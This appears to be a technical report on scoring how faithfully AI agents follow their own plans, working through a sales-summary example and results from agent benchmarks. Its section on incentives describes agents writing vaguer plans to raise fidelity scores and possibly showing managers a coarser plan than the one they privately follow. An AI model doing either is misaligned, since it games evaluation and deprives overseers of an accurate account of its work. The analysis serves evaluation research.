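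The default matters most when someone averages scores over many runs. Suppose an agent states a plan in 60 of 100 runs and scores 0.7 on average in those. If the other 40 runs score 1 by default, the overall average is 0.82. If the agent stopped writing plans, the average would rise to 1, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who saw only the average. Excluding runs without a plan from the average and reporting their number separately would avoid this.

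DeepEval's guide to its agent metrics recommends using plan adherence together with plan quality for agents that have an explicit planning phase. This offers some protection against vague plans. According to DeepEval's *Plan Quality*, when Jev is the judge, one of the questions is whether every step is specific enough to execute, and a vague step counts against the plan. But an agent that states no plan scores 1 on this metric too, so "Prepare the summary, send it out" could score lower on quality than no plan at all.

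### What "send it out" hides

Plan A has a more ordinary fault than an empty plan. Its two steps accurately describe what the agent went on to do, and a busy manager might well approve them, but many different runs would have matched them equally well. Three possible endings to the sales job show this. In the last, the agent doesn't look up the finance team's address and writes only to the outsider.

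| Who receives the summary | Plan A: coverage | Plan A: explained share | Plan B: coverage | Plan B: explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance team only | 2/2 | 8/8 | 4/4 | 8/8 |
| Finance team and outside address | 2/2 | 9/9 | 4/4 | 8/9 |
| Outside address only | 2/2 | 7/7 | 3/4 | 6/7 |

Every run scores 1 on both measures against Plan A, including the one in which the finance team never gets its summary. A manager who sees only the plan and the score can't tell a job done properly from a leak. The three runs get different scores against Plan B. The differences are small, but each comes with an unmatched call or step that the manager can look up.

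A sensible evaluator might read "send it out" as "send it to the people who asked for it", which is surely how the manager took it. On that reading, c9 matches no step, and Plan A's explained share in the middle row falls to 8/9. But the plan doesn't specify the recipients, so two careful evaluators could reasonably give the same run different scores, depending on how much each fills in.

### Whether the score is wrong

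There is a good argument that the high score is correct. The agent said it would prepare a summary and send it out, and it did. Someone who promises to come by this week and arrives on Thursday has kept their promise as fully as someone who promises to come on Thursday at nine and does. If the manager cared who received the summary, they should have objected when the agent presented its plan. A poor plan is a separate fault, which is why Jia and colleagues gave plan quality its own judge. Lowering the adherence score as well would penalize the agent twice for the same fault and blur the useful distinction between making a good plan and following it.

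All of this is correct if we consider only Plan A and its trace. An evaluator asked only whether the agent followed Plan A should answer yes. But people commonly use the score for something else, and then it becomes misleading.

One such use is comparing agents. Suppose two agents make the same nine calls, one after stating Plan A and the other after stating Plan B. The first gets the higher explained share and so ranks above the second, even though both leaked the same figures and the second gave the manager a better chance of noticing the leak. This problem doesn't arise when every agent works from the same plan, written by somebody else, as with the standing instructions that Liu and colleagues studied, because any vagueness in the wording then raises all the agents' scores.

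Comparisons over time carry the same risk. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, discuss earlier research in which eyewitnesses described a filmed robbery 40 days after seeing it. They were about 90% accurate, as accurate as people were soon after the event, and they offered just as many statements. But two independent judges rated the later statements as coarser, so the witnesses had stayed accurate by giving less detail as their memories faded. A fidelity score could likewise hold steady from one version of an agent to the next only because the agent's plans had become vaguer.

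A plan can be accurate without helping people predict what the agent will do, yet people also read a high fidelity score as a sign that the agent is predictable. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, which will almost certainly prove correct but is useless for making a decision. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argue that any assessment of an estimate should take into account the people who have to act on it. For an agent's plan, those people include the manager who approves it.

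### The incentive to commit to less

An agent that gains from a high fidelity score has a reason to write vaguer plans. Before it starts, it doesn't know which file has the right figures or whether the dates will need repair. Each detail it adds to the plan is something it may have to depart from during the run, which would lower its score, and it gets no extra credit for being specific.

Goldsmith and colleagues studied a similar choice in people. They gave students 40 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, and asked for each answer as both a narrow range and a wide one. On average, the wide ranges were about five times as wide as the narrow ones. In the first experiment, 32% of the narrow answers and 75% of the wide ones were correct. The students then chose which of their two answers to give, imagining themselves as expert witnesses before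 a government committee.

In the third experiment, money was at stake. A correct wide answer earned 1 shekel, and any wrong answer cost 1. A correct narrow answer earned 2 shekels for half of the questions and 5 for the rest. If R is the reward for a correct narrow answer, its expected payoff is (R + 1) × P(narrow) − 1, where P(narrow) is the chance that it is right. The wide answer's is 2 × P(wide) − 1. The narrow answer is therefore the better bet when

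P(narrow) > 2 ÷ (R + 1) × P(wide)

The table applies this rule. Its last row is a hypothetical case that wasn't part of the experiment. It shows what would have happened, based on the students' average accuracy, if both kinds of answer had paid the same.

| Reward for a correct narrow answer | Narrow is the better bet if its chance of being right exceeds | Always answering narrowly, per 40 questions | Always answering widely, per 40 questions |
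|---|---|---|---|
| 5 shekels | a third of the wide answer's chance | +17.9 | +9.6 |
| 2 shekels | two thirds of the wide answer's chance | −10.9 | +8.9 |
| 1 shekel | the wide answer's chance | about −21 | about +10 |

A fidelity score resembles the last row. It counts each completed step as one, however much or little the step specified. A broad step is at least as likely as a narrow one to match what happens, so an agent that optimizes only for the score gains nothing by choosing the narrow one.

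The students responded somewhat to the rewards. They chose narrow answers for 19% of the questions when those answers paid 2 shekels and for 29% when they paid 5. They also took more chances at the higher reward, where 45% of the narrow answers they chose were right, compared with 65% at the lower one.

But people are less vague than they would be if they cared only about accuracy. In the first experiment, nobody paid the students for detail, yet they chose the narrow answer 41% of the time, and their accuracy was 59% when it could have been 75%. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, especially when they knew little about the subject. They seem to have felt that a very wide answer wasn't worth giving. Language models learn from human writing and might have picked up some of this reluctance to be vague, but training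 that rewards fidelity could remove it.

The incentive for agents to write vague plans is inferred from how the scores work and from experiments on people. It could affect plans even if no agent intends it. A developer who tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one with the best plan-adherence score may end up with the one that produces the shortest, loosest plans. Training on the score could have the same effect more quickly.

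Rewarding task success as well gives a developer some protection against vague plans, because very coarse plans tend to make agents less effective. But an agent could show people a vaguer plan than the one it works from. It could work out the file names and recipients in its private reasoning, do the job well, and still present the manager with "prepare the summary, send it out".

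## Why a detailed plan is marked down for harmless variation

A manager can check much more against Plan C than against Plan A, yet the sales agent scores worse on Plan C. Most managers would care about only two of the mismatches, the skipped check of the summary and the email to an outside address (c9). The rest are harmless variation, meaning differences between plan and trace that change nothing the plan's reader had reason to care about. The agent opened an extra file, repeated a calculation that had failed, and looked up the finance team instead of two of its members.

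Extra steps hurt a score that requires every step to match. Narrower steps are harder to match, so they lower coverage as well.

### What step count does on its own

If each step independently has the same chance q of matching a call, the chance that all n steps match is qⁿ. The all-in-order score also requires the right order, so its average can't exceed qⁿ. Average coverage stays at q regardless of n, because each of the n steps adds q/n to it.

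| Steps in the plan | Average coverage if q = 0.95 | Chance that every step matches | Average coverage if q = 0.85 | Chance that every step matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Only the number of steps changes down each column of the table. With a 20-step plan, an agent that matches 95% of steps on average fails the all-in-order test nearly two times in three. It would have to match about 99.5% to pass nine times in ten. Reading from left to right shows the effect of a lower q, which applies if greater specificity makes steps harder to match.

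Real mismatches are often not independent. An agent that opens the wrong file may miss several later steps because of it. If all the steps matched or failed together, the chance of a full match would be 0.95 for a plan of any length. When failures cluster, that chance can therefore fall much more slowly with plan length than it does in the table.

The formula also assumes that each new step adds a new risk. Splitting "find the sales file, then compute totals by region" into two steps adds no risk if the evaluator already required both halves. But coverage requires only one matching call per step, so the undivided step can pass with half its work undone. In that case, splitting the step rightly lowers the score.

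### Six common variations

An agent that carries out Plan C in exactly eight calls, one per step and in order, scores 1 on all three measures. Each row below changes one thing about that run. Each call can still match only one step, and it must name any file or person that the step names.

| Change to the run | Coverage | Explained share | All-in-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry: the first computation fails and the agent repeats it | 8/8 | 8/9 | 1 |
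| Extra look-up: the agent also opens another version of the file | 8/8 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Split call: the agent computes the totals in two calls | 8/8 | 8/9 | 1 |
| Merged call: one call looks up both the lead and the analyst | 7/8 | 7/7 | 0 |
| Equivalent tool: the agent lists the folder instead of searching it | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0 |
| Changed order: the agent looks up the analyst before the lead | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0 |

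If several calls could match one step, none of these changes would lower any score against Plan B, because its four steps are broad enough to cover them all.

Researchers who train and test agents encounter the same variations. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that agents may make independent read-only calls in different orders, and that settings such as the maximum number of results can differ between equally valid runs. Its training reward therefore compares both the calls and the final database, and subtracts a penalty for length. *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that work with maps and geographic data, says that many operations are interchangeable but leaves defining which runs are equivalent to future work.

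An extra look-up isn't always neutral, though. In one run in *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), GPT-4.1 already had the name it needed, "Regency Cafe", but made another call to be careful, which lowered its efficiency score. That call seems harmless, but across all the runs, failed attempts contained more unnecessary calls than successful ones. An evaluator may therefore want to see such calls even if they shouldn't count against fidelity.

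### Independent steps and their order

A numbered list puts every step in a sequence, even if the work doesn't require one. If k steps don't depend on each other, they can be done in k! (k factorial) equally good orders, and the list shows only one of them. Three independent steps have 6 orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

Most plans mix dependent and independent steps. In Plan C, suppose that each of the first five steps needs the one before it, and that the email has to come last. The two lookups can then go anywhere before the email. That gives 7!/5!, or 42, acceptable orders, but the all-in-order score gives a 0 to the 41 that differ from the plan. The agent's chance of passing is probably better than 1 in 42, since an agent that has just written a list will tend to follow it.

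A partial order avoids this by recording only which steps must come before which others. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) treats each trace as one possible sequence drawn from a hidden partial order, and tries to recover that order from several traces. An evaluator could also ask about each pair of steps directly. *ParaAgent* (2026) gives a language-model judge four possible answers:

- The later call needs a value that only the earlier call can supply, as the email needs an address.
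- The later call needs something that the earlier one created or changed, such as summary.md.
- The calls usually occur in this order, but only from habit.
- The calls are independent.

Only the first two justify marking an agent down for changing the order. *TRAJECT-Bench* similarly separates calls that can run in parallel from chains in which each call depends on another, and reports whether the agent respected the dependencies.

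### Tests for "harmless"

An evaluator needs some way to decide which variations to forgive. Four tests cover much of what a manager is likely to care about:

1. Did the run produce the same end state?
2. Did the agent use the same permissions?
3. Did the same people receive information?
4. Can the manager undo as much as before?

The first test is the most common but is too weak to use alone. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a judge that reads two runs and decides only whether they reach the same task-relevant outcome, because comparing the types of action can penalize valid alternatives. But an agent can behave badly and still reach a good outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models that handled simulated airline and retail customers. Between 27% and 78% of the runs scored as successes on the benchmark involved a violation, such as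 a disallowed action, an invented policy or a fabricated price. A model identified the violations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% to 95% of them when they checked all 131 airline cases.

The tests for permissions and recipients have to be separate because access to information doesn't imply permission to pass it on. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate in a delivery request but not in a question to product support. The fourth test can use the classification in *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which sorts actions by how fully they can be undone. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and deleting a newly created file exactly reverses its creation. A sent email can only be followed by a correction, and deleting unique data without a backup is irreversible.

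The tests give different results for three departures from Plan C:

| Test | Opens a second version of the sales file | Skips the check of the summary | Emails an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same end state | Yes, if the totals come from the planned file | Yes, if the summary was correct | No, an outsider now has a copy |
| Same permissions | Yes, unless access to that file is restricted | Yes | Only if the agent may email outsiders |
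| Same recipients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same ability to undo | Yes | Yes | No |

Opening the second file is harmless unless the agent took its figures from that file without saying so. Emailing an outsider is clearly a failure, but an evaluator who checked only the company's files and the finance team's inbox would miss it.

The skipped check is the hard case. If the summary happened to be correct, the omission passes all four tests, but the manager still had reason to care. Checks are there to catch errors, and the agent couldn't know whether this run had one. So a fifth test is necessary: would the run have ended equally well if there had been an error? Here it would not, because a wrong total would have gone to the finance team. Planned checks, approvals and backups should therefore count as binding even when skipping them did no damage.

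### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

Commercial tools usually let the evaluator choose how much variation to accept. Google Cloud offers three all-or-nothing comparisons between an agent's calls and a reference list:

- Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with nothing added.
- In-order match requires every reference call in the stated order but allows other calls in between.
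- Any-order match requires every reference call and ignores both order and additions.

Exact match rejects all six variations of Plan C. In-order match accepts the retry and the extra look-up, and any-order match also accepts the changed order. Neither of these two accepts an equivalent tool. A split or merged call passes only if the evaluator is flexible about arguments and how many reference calls one call can match.

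The *Evaluation Criteria* documentation for Google's agent development kit (ADK) describes the same three rules, with exact match as the default. It recommends exact match for enforcing a specific path, in-order match for a few key calls that must follow a sequence, and any-order match for cases such as five searches on one subject. LangChain, another agent toolkit, suggests a strict comparison when the agent must look up a policy before authorizing something, and an unordered one when it is gathering information. In Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator*, a language-model judge can use all three rules as aids, and a sample rubric gives half marks for using the right tools in the wrong order.

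Like coverage, the two looser rules ignore every extra call, including an email to an outsider. Exact match would reject a run with that email, but it would also give a 0 to an agent that only repeated a failed calculation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has a similar limit, because it checks whether the agent performed a set of consequential actions and doesn't penalize repeated calls or detours. If that set contained only the email to the finance team, the run that also emailed an outsider would count as complete.

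Evaluators can also list several acceptable routes. *AuditKIT* scores each run against the one that fits best. This is fairer than using one route, but choosing the route after seeing the run inflates the score somewhat. With 42 orders for Plan C alone, listing every route soon becomes impractical.

### Valid runs that strict rules reject

There is good evidence that strict rules reject valid work, although it comes from scoring task success, not adherence to a plan. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents, covering four language models and five existing benchmarks. Experts judged whether each run had succeeded, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own rules.

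The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. When the rules did pass a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. In one example, a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

Strict rules also changed which agent looked better. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the success rates were:

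| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL scores higher than GPT-4o under the rules but 9 percentage points lower when experts judge them. So we can't assume that a strict evaluator lowers every agent's score by about the same amount.

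The language-model judges tended to make the opposite error and accept failed runs. None of the 12 reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs they accepted were failures, and they readily accepted an agent's mistaken account of what it had done. Later judges did better. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested one on the same runs and found that its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 5.9%, compared with 9.8% for the rules. A version of that judge built on a different model was almost as precise as the rules, but it was also too strict and missed more of the successes.

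The 44% figure doesn't apply to fidelity scores, because the benchmarks' rules mostly check answers and final pages. Comparing a run with a detailed plan means checking every call, so there are many more points at which the run can be rejected over something trivial.

### Acceptable paths as an automaton

*CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) uses a deterministic finite automaton to describe all the acceptable paths for a task without listing every possible run. The automaton is a set of states with rules for which action leads from one state to the next. An action is a tool call and its arguments, so watering plant A and watering plant B are different actions.

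For each state, the automaton sorts the available actions into three groups. Some actions advance the task, and others, such as rereading a file, leave the state unchanged. Any action with no rule in that state counts as harmful, and the automaton records it and stays in the same state. Whether a call is harmful can therefore depend on the state, as with a bank transfer, which is harmful before authorization but fine after it.

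The software then condenses the agent's path by dropping the actions that changed nothing, and compares the rest with "golden" paths, which contain no loops and no harmful calls. Five metrics summarize the result:

| Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Path correctness | 1 − 2d ÷ (a + g + d), where a and g are the lengths of the agent's condensed path and the golden path, and d is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The best-fitting golden path counts. |
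| Path correctness with order | The average of path correctness and a measure of how well the order of the matched actions agrees |
| Prefix criticality | 1 minus a weighted share of harmful calls, in which earlier calls weigh more |
| Harmful-call rate | Harmful calls ÷ all calls in the condensed path |
| Efficiency | Length of a golden path ÷ all calls in the original run |

For the sales job, suppose the automaton requires only that the agent write the summary and then email it to the finance team. Condensing the agent's path removes the searches, the extra file and the failed calculation, which leaves c6, c8 and c9. The golden path is c6 and c8. Deleting c9 makes the two paths match, so path correctness is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The harmful-call rate is 1/3. Without c9, path correctness would be 1. In-order and any-order matching can't distinguish a harmful extra call like c9 from the harmless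 ones.

Suppose the automaton also requires the check before any email. Both emails now count as harmful, because the agent sent them in a state that didn't permit emails. Path correctness drops to 0.50 and the harmful-call rate rises to 2/3. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so the result depends heavily on what the automaton's author considered necessary.

Michelakis and colleagues tested eight models, most of them small, in 14 simulated settings with about ten tasks each. They compared the metrics with two conventional checks, one of the final state and one of whether the run contained the minimum necessary calls. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% on the second check, close to o4-mini's 79.8%, but its path correctness was 0.46 against 0.81, and it averaged 4.1 harmful calls per run against 1.4. In the legal compliance tasks, every run reached the right final state, but path correctness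 averaged only 0.41. One agent enforced a policy without first checking, as it was supposed to, whether the policy was part of the terms of service.

These results show that an evaluator can ignore harmless repetition and still find problems that aren't visible in the final state. They don't show that the label "harmful" agrees with human judgment, since it also covers any action the author failed to anticipate. A variant of path correctness partly allows for this by deleting each call labeled harmful from the agent's path, or replacing it with a permitted read, and adding the repaired versions to the reference paths. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0.65, but the variant is just as lenient toward calls that really were unsafe.

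Each task also needed its own manually verified automaton, which is practical for a benchmark but much less so for a plan that an agent has just written. The automata in *CORE* describe the task rather than the agent's plan. To score fidelity, someone would have to build an automaton from the plan and decide which of the plan's details were essential.

### Literal fidelity and fidelity in what matters

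Some people would object to forgiving any of this variation. The agent wrote "look up the finance lead" and didn't do it. They would say it failed to follow its plan, whatever the effect, and a score that ignores the omission no longer measures whether the agent follows its plans. Agent GPA's judge treats omitted steps this way.

This position is stronger than it first appears, because the evaluator may not know why a detail was in the plan. Using the team's address saves the agent two lookups, but if it reaches twelve people, ten more receive the summary than if the agent had written to the lead and the analyst. Plan C's last step does say "the finance team", so perhaps the manager expected that, or perhaps they took it to mean the two people the plan had just mentioned. An evaluator who calls the change harmless is deciding for the manager which was meant. In some work, following the procedure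 is also part of doing the job correctly. *AgentLTL* gives the example of a medical triage agent that skips a required check for treatments that would be unsafe for the patient, which is a failure even if its recommendation turns out to be right.

Still, a score that treats every departure from the plan as a broken promise is nearly useless for finding the serious ones. If an employee promises to phone a colleague for an address but finds it in the directory instead, the change isn't worth recording. If a changed detail did matter, the manager needs to know which one it was, and a lower score doesn't show that.

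The two positions are about different quantities. Literal fidelity is whether the calls match the plan as written, while fidelity in what matters is whether they match it in the respects its reader had reason to care about. If the team's address reaches only the lead and the analyst, and the figures came from the planned file, forgiving the harmless variations raises the sales agent's coverage of Plan C from 5/8 to 7/8 and its explained share from 5/9 to 8/9. The skipped check is then the only step without a match, and the email to the outsider is the only unexplained call.

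Literal fidelity is the right measure when a regulation or contract prescribes the steps, or when developers want to know whether an update changed an agent's behavior. It is also right for an auditor who will read the plan instead of the trace and needs to know whether the plan is an accurate record. Fidelity in what matters suits a manager who approved a plan to control its consequences, and it is fairer for comparing agents whose plans differ in how detailed they are. It is also safer as a training reward, provided the judge can't be persuaded to excuse real violations. An agent rewarded for literal fidelity would learn to look up the finance lead even when it already had the address, or to leave the lookup out of its plan.

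## What measured scores show about plan length

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents kept to plans of different lengths. Scores were usually lower for longer plans, and often much lower. But the agents wrote their own plans, for tasks of very different difficulty, so the results combine the effect of detail on the score with everything else that makes a long plan hard to follow.

### How often agents kept to their plans

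The study uses four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a text-based simulated home. Mind2Web has 1,341 website tasks and WebArena has 204, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports from real software projects. Three open-weight models attempted them: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current agents may well follow their plans more often.

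Each model chose a planning style and wrote a plan. A general-purpose agent loop then received the plan in its instructions, but nothing in the software made the agent follow it. Afterward, a rule-based program called the verifier passed a run only if it had an all-in-order score of 1 on the steps the verifier could score. The verifier checks whether the agent took an action, not whether the action worked.

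The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, averaged over three repetitions. An asterisk marks groups with very few plans.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0* | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0* |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
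| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0* |
| SWE-bench | Qwen | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
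| WebArena | Qwen | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek passed with 73.3% of its shortest plans and 5.9% of its longest. The drop was sharpest on ALFWorld, with almost no passes beyond seven steps. Scores rose only on SWE-bench, where DeepSeek and Gemma did slightly better with 8–10 steps than with 6–7. DeepSeek's increase may be noise, since its score for 8–10 steps had a standard deviation of 12 points across repetitions.

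The paper's text and table disagree about WebArena. In the text, WebArena is a special case with short plans, which averaged 3.3 to 3.8 steps, and 65.6% to 69.1% of runs passed. In the table, plans averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps and 42.2% to 67.9% of runs passed. This section uses the table's figures. On those figures, short plans can't explain WebArena's high pass rates, because plans of 4–5 steps passed 59% to 69% of the time on WebArena and 13% to 50% elsewhere.

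### Whether step count explains the decline

If each step independently had the same chance q of matching, a plan of n steps would pass at most qⁿ of the time. The nth root of a pass rate is therefore the chance per step that would produce it. The next table lists this chance for five of the twelve rows, using 3, 4.5, 6.5 and 9 steps as typical lengths for the first four groups.

| Benchmark and model | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
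|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| WebArena, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

If step count were the only influence, the chance would be the same across each row. Gemma's chance on WebArena is nearly constant. On ALFWorld, Gemma's and Qwen's pass rates fall much faster than the formula predicts, so something besides step count must be making their longer plans harder to match. DeepSeek's chance on Mind2Web drops mainly between the first two groups. If its shortest plans averaged two steps instead of three, the chance for the first group would be 0.86 and the drop would be smaller. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's pass rate falls more slowly than the formula predicts.

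A constant per-step chance along a row doesn't prove that step count is the only cause. Suppose half of the runs have a 0.95 chance of passing each step and the other half have a 0.60 chance. Then 54% of 3-step plans pass, which implies a per-step chance of 0.81, and 32% of 9-step plans pass, which implies 0.88. The implied chance rises because nearly all the long plans that pass belong to the easier half. This rise could cancel out a tendency for steps to get harder as plans get longer.

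Steps vary a lot in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on single writing instructions ranged from 62%, for one about character counts, to 100%. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the strategy for long puzzles and found that their errors clustered on a few hard steps. Two plans of equal length can therefore have very different chances of passing.

### What else changes with plan length

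Longer plans are often written for longer tasks. In ALFWorld, an expert needs 3.8 steps on average to examine an object under a lamp and 8.7 to find two objects and put them away. The agents using the general-purpose loop also solved far fewer of the longer tasks. Long plans could therefore fail more often because the tasks are harder, even if detail had no effect on the score.

Some of the decline probably comes from agents actually departing from the plan. An agent that loses its way halfway through a ten-step plan should get a low fidelity score. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes agents whose early mistakes lead to later ones. By one manual review's estimate, about 48% of failed ALFWorld runs resembled this pattern.

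Planning style also affects the results. A sequential plan can be revised after each step, a predefined plan is fixed from the start, and a hierarchical plan breaks the job into goals and sub-steps. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 4.1 steps and passed 56.6% of the time. Its predefined plans were only slightly longer, at 4.7 steps, but passed 29.0% of the time, compared with the roughly 52% that the constant-chance formula predicts for that length. The same loop carried out both kinds of plan, so the difference must come from the plans or the tasks.

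Specificity is one possible explanation. The ALFWorld and SWE-bench prompts for predefined plans tell the model to be specific because nobody will revise the plan. If the Mind2Web plans were similarly specific, they would have been harder to match. But the model also chose the plan style for each task, and it may have chosen predefined plans for harder tasks. Oota and colleagues don't measure specificity, so we can't separate these explanations.

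A few long plans had little chance of passing because they listed alternatives. For example, a search plan for heating a tomato and throwing it away has one route that begins at the fridge and another that begins at the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato on the first route has no reason to try the second. DeepSeek's search plans on ALFWorld averaged 16.8 steps, and none passed. Each repetition had only a handful of these plans, but they probably account for many of DeepSeek's plans with more than ten steps.

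### How much of each plan the agents completed

Oota and colleagues also report the average share of plan steps that the agents completed, a measure similar to coverage. These runs used a separate program for each planning style instead of the general-purpose loop. The ALFWorld results below include ranges across the three models.

| Planning style | Steps per plan | Average share completed | Runs that completed the whole plan | Tasks solved |
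|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.8–4.1 | 1.00 | 100% | 55–66% |
| Predefined | 5.9–6.2 | 0.86–0.93 | 54–73% | 52–56% |
| Hierarchical | 10.5–13.2 | 0.79–0.85 | 30–41% | 60–84% |

Completion falls as plans get longer, but the comparison isn't a fair test of length because every run had the same budget of 24 actions in the simulated home. That allows six actions per step for a 4-step plan and fewer than two for a 13-step plan. An agent that spends several actions looking for a mug may run out before it reaches the last few steps.

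The failures also cluster in the same runs, as we would expect if the budget cuts off the ends of plans. DeepSeek completed 81% of the steps in its hierarchical plans on average. If each of the 13 steps had succeeded or failed independently, it would have completed the whole plan in about 7% of runs, but it did so in 37%.

The perfect sequential score is much less impressive because the model can replan. After each sequential step, it can continue, revise the remaining steps or stop, a flexibility that a predefined plan lacks. The instructions for judging adherence use the plan in force after any revision, so a step the agent drops can disappear from the count. DeepSeek's sequential runs averaged 4.07 planned steps and 4.07 completed ones, and the planned and completed averages also match exactly for the other two models.

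On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's plans were nearly equal in length across all three styles. It completed 80% of the steps in sequential plans (4.4 steps on average), 56% in predefined plans (4.6) and 54% in hierarchical plans (4.8). Because the plans were so similar in length, these large differences suggest that style and replanning strongly affect the share of steps completed.

Choosing a type of plan by its completion score can mean choosing the one that solves fewer tasks. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every sequential plan and had a lower completion score with hierarchical ones, but it solved 84% of tasks with hierarchical plans and 63% with sequential ones. The programs that carried out the hierarchical steps had instructions to treat each step as a hint and ignore it if the task needed something else.

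### Two people reading the same runs

To check the verifier, two people independently judged whether the agent had kept to the plan's structure in 100 ALFWorld runs from the general-purpose loop. They agreed on 71 runs.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who answer at random will also agree fairly often. If each says yes to a third of the runs, for example, they will agree on about 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

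kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.35, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. The annotators therefore agreed on about 16 more runs than expected by chance, compared with 45 more if they had agreed on every run.

The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues conclude that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. That is a reasonable defense of the verifier, but it doesn't make the pass rates reliable. If careful readers often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan, a pass rate of 30% could have been quite different with another reader or set of matching rules.

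Errors in matching could also produce some of the decline with length. If the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of the steps that agents carried out, an agent that followed every plan perfectly would pass 86% of the time on three-step plans but only 60% on ten-step plans. Oota and colleagues don't report agreement by plan length, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Comparing plans with other plans

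In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied how closely model-written plans match human ones. They also ran agents on both kinds of plan, but their matching figures compare plans only with other plans. Those figures show how much the treatment of split steps can matter.

The researchers used 104 web tasks for which experts had already marked the essential stages. GPT-5 nano turned these stages into short written plans, which the researchers checked and corrected. Models then wrote their own plans for the same tasks, either in ordinary language or in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation in which each step is a named action with its details. GPT-5 nano compared the two sets of plans and labeled each step in the human-checked plans as an exact match, a partial match, missing, or split into several steps in the model's own plan.

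With GPT-5 nano as the planner, ordinary-language plans matched 60.6% of human steps exactly and split another 29.5%. PDDL plans matched 67.7% and split 22.7%. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that PDDL brings plans closer to human ones. But if a split step counts as a match, the difference almost disappears, and the same happens with the other two models they tested:

| Planner | Exact matches: ordinary language | Exact matches: PDDL | Exact or split: ordinary language | Exact or split: PDDL |
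|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 60.6% | 67.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.9% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.4% | 64.3% | 79.9% | 80.4% |

One human step was to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list. A PDDL plan split this into two steps, selecting the top result and adding it to the wish list. Exact-match scoring penalizes the split even though nothing is missing.

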